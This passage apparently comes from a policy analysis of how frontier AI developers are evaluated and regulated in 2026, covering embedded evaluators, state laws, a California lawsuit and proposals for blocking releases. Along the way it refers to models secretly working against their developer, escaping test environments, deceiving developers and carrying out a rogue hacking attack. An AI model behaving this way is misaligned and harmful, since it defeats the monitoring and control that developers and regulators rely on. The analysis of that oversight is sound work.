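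METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. CyberScoop's description of SecureBio as having "employee-like access" therefore seems too generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially.

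OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which analyses the inner workings of models).

| Assessor | Announced length | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | four months, with a team of six | whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
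| METR | none | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance |
| Goodfire | none | models' inner workings during training | findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The lengths for Apollo and Transluce come from their announcements, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports most of the limits and adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own accounts support much of the article's criticism.

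Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Employees help outsiders see what they are missing, she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for outside assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

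Apollo did secure some protection. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the four assessors good choices, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

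None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release. Evaluators can only report their findings, and the developer decides how to respond. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike METR, bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its conduct.

Reporting can still affect a hold if it happens early enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees a model during training can raise a problem before the company has set a launch date. But Apollo's and Transluce's pilots are short and could end before OpenAI makes its next important decision.

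### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and breaking it carries no legal penalty. Anthropic cites it as a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four assessors partly as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither company says the accord requires it to delay a model.

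The accord may have made Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access easier to abandon. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's November announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge, and finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

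### State laws and the case against OpenAI

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. No official has to approve the report, and the law gives nobody the power to delay the release.

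SB 53 gives a company's own promises some legal force. If a developer states in its framework that it will not release a model without certain safeguards, breaking that promise can cost it up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.001% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Companies write the rules they have to follow under SB 53, which also gives them a reason to promise less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic may therefore be able to breach the policy without breaching the framework that California enforces.

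The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and made the law much more like California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with disclosure duties and fines of up to $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for later ones.

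California has also turned to older laws. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. The suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

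Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The changes include monitoring and secure test environments, and he also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Bonta counts 80 incidents. If each were one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, though a court might count differently.

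A court order would matter more than the money. If a judge barred OpenAI from testing models without certain monitors, OpenAI would have to build those monitors before it could finish testing its next model, which might delay the release. But the suit concerns how OpenAI tests models rather than whether it may release them, and it had not led to a judgment by 4 December. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

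### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act goes further than either state law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's fine for a single violation.

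The EU AI Act doesn't require the European Commission's approval before a release, so a developer can launch a model in Europe and wait to see whether the Commission objects. The Commission would need evidence to act, and the developer holds most of it. The Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations, but by then the public may have had the model for weeks. Its power over a model that a company uses only internally in the United States is much less certain. A developer could also respond to a restriction by keeping a model out of Europe while selling it elsewhere.

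The Commission had not publicly restricted or recalled a frontier model by 4 December, but companies do report to it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. It contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

### Proposals for a power to block

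The US Commerce Department can use export controls to take a model off the market, as it did in the Fable 5 suspension. Congress did not write those controls for AI safety, and they include no test that a model could pass to return to the market. Anthropic has instead proposed a power specifically for AI safety.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warned against overly broad powers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. According to Quartz (2026), civil penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Such a penalty would be harder to treat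 as a cost of doing business than SB 53's $1 million.

Amodei's essay of 30 November extends the power to internal deployment and training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

- Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test models and audit developers. The authorities can block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable, under a defined procedure.
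- Every frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators.
- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
- The authorities set safety and security standards for each level of capability, and can block training or deployment of a model that does not meet them.

The second and fifth principles both allow a model's release to be blocked. Under the second, officials would have to find that the particular model poses an unacceptable risk. Under the fifth, they would set a standard in advance, and a developer that didn't meet it would have to wait even if nobody could show that harm was near. The fifth principle goes well beyond Anthropic's draft bill from earlier in the autumn, which required a near-term risk of very serious harm before a release could be blocked.

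Outsiders could rarely tell what would end the voluntary holds, and a published standard would help with that. But somebody has to write the standard. Developers and officials could also still dispute whether a model had crossed a threshold, because testers often cannot measure a model's abilities precisely, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

A weaker option is to require testing without giving the evaluator power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a plan under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

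*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes more than Amodei does. Its first option is a legally mandated, temporary pause in improving frontier models, including internal ones. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until rules exist under which training could safely resume.

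Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The bill would block the most powerful future systems, but developers could still release models below the limit without waiting.

### Who would oversee the regulator

Amodei's plan depends on officials and evaluators who understand frontier models, and many people with that understanding have worked for or with the companies that build them. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (HotAir, 2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative site, claims that the outside auditors are legally separate from Anthropic but not separate in practice, because the same movement and funders connect them. On this view, Anthropic's associates would end up auditing its competitors.

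The article asserts much of this without proof, and METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. But the conflict of interest is a reasonable concern. A rule against owning a company's shares does not cover an evaluator who hopes to work there next year, or who would lose access by being too critical. Government examiners with secure funding would be more independent, though an agency would have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire them.

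HotAir also published an objection to the scope of Anthropic's draft legislation, which defines frontier models as those trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Current frontier models use about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times as many, and the California and New York laws set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Anthropic's lower threshold could cover smaller companies whose models are far from the frontier, which would help Anthropic compete with them. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold.

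thezvi supports much of the plan but asks who would decide what belongs in a risk assessment and whether it was good enough. A company that wanted to could write a report that met the rules and revealed little. thezvi also doubts that mandatory tests would have much effect unless a bad result had clear consequences, since the major laboratories already test their models.

A regulator could also misuse its power, for example by blocking a company that had fallen out with the president. Amodei's defined procedure would offer some protection, because officials would have to give reasons that the company could contest. But unless Congress also limited the Commerce Department's existing powers, an official who found the new procedure too slow could still use export controls.

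### Rivals abroad

President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up, InfoCom reports. HotAir makes the same case against Amodei's proposal, which it says would bind only American laboratories. As evidence that the gap is small, it cites Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model published on 4 November by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index.

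One index is weak evidence of overall ability, and in July the UK's AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Even that lead isn't long compared with the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which would use up 28% to 74% of the lead if research stopped completely. The actual loss would be smaller because some research would continue, but it would recur with each significantly better model.

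Amodei proposes slowing China down as well. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and act against companies that train their models on the outputs of American models. He argues that a larger lead would give American developers time to be careful. The plan therefore depends on controls that smugglers and foreign suppliers can weaken, and it may make cooperation with China harder. HotAir reports that China's state-run Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook".

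The objection about China is stronger when officials block a hosted American model because criminals could misuse it, since the benefit shrinks once people can download a comparable Chinese model. Blocking a model because it escapes from test environments or deceives its developer still protects the public from the harm that model would have done, whatever Chinese companies release.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by 4 December. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. The White House may oppose it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a law allowing the government to block releases would probably need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.
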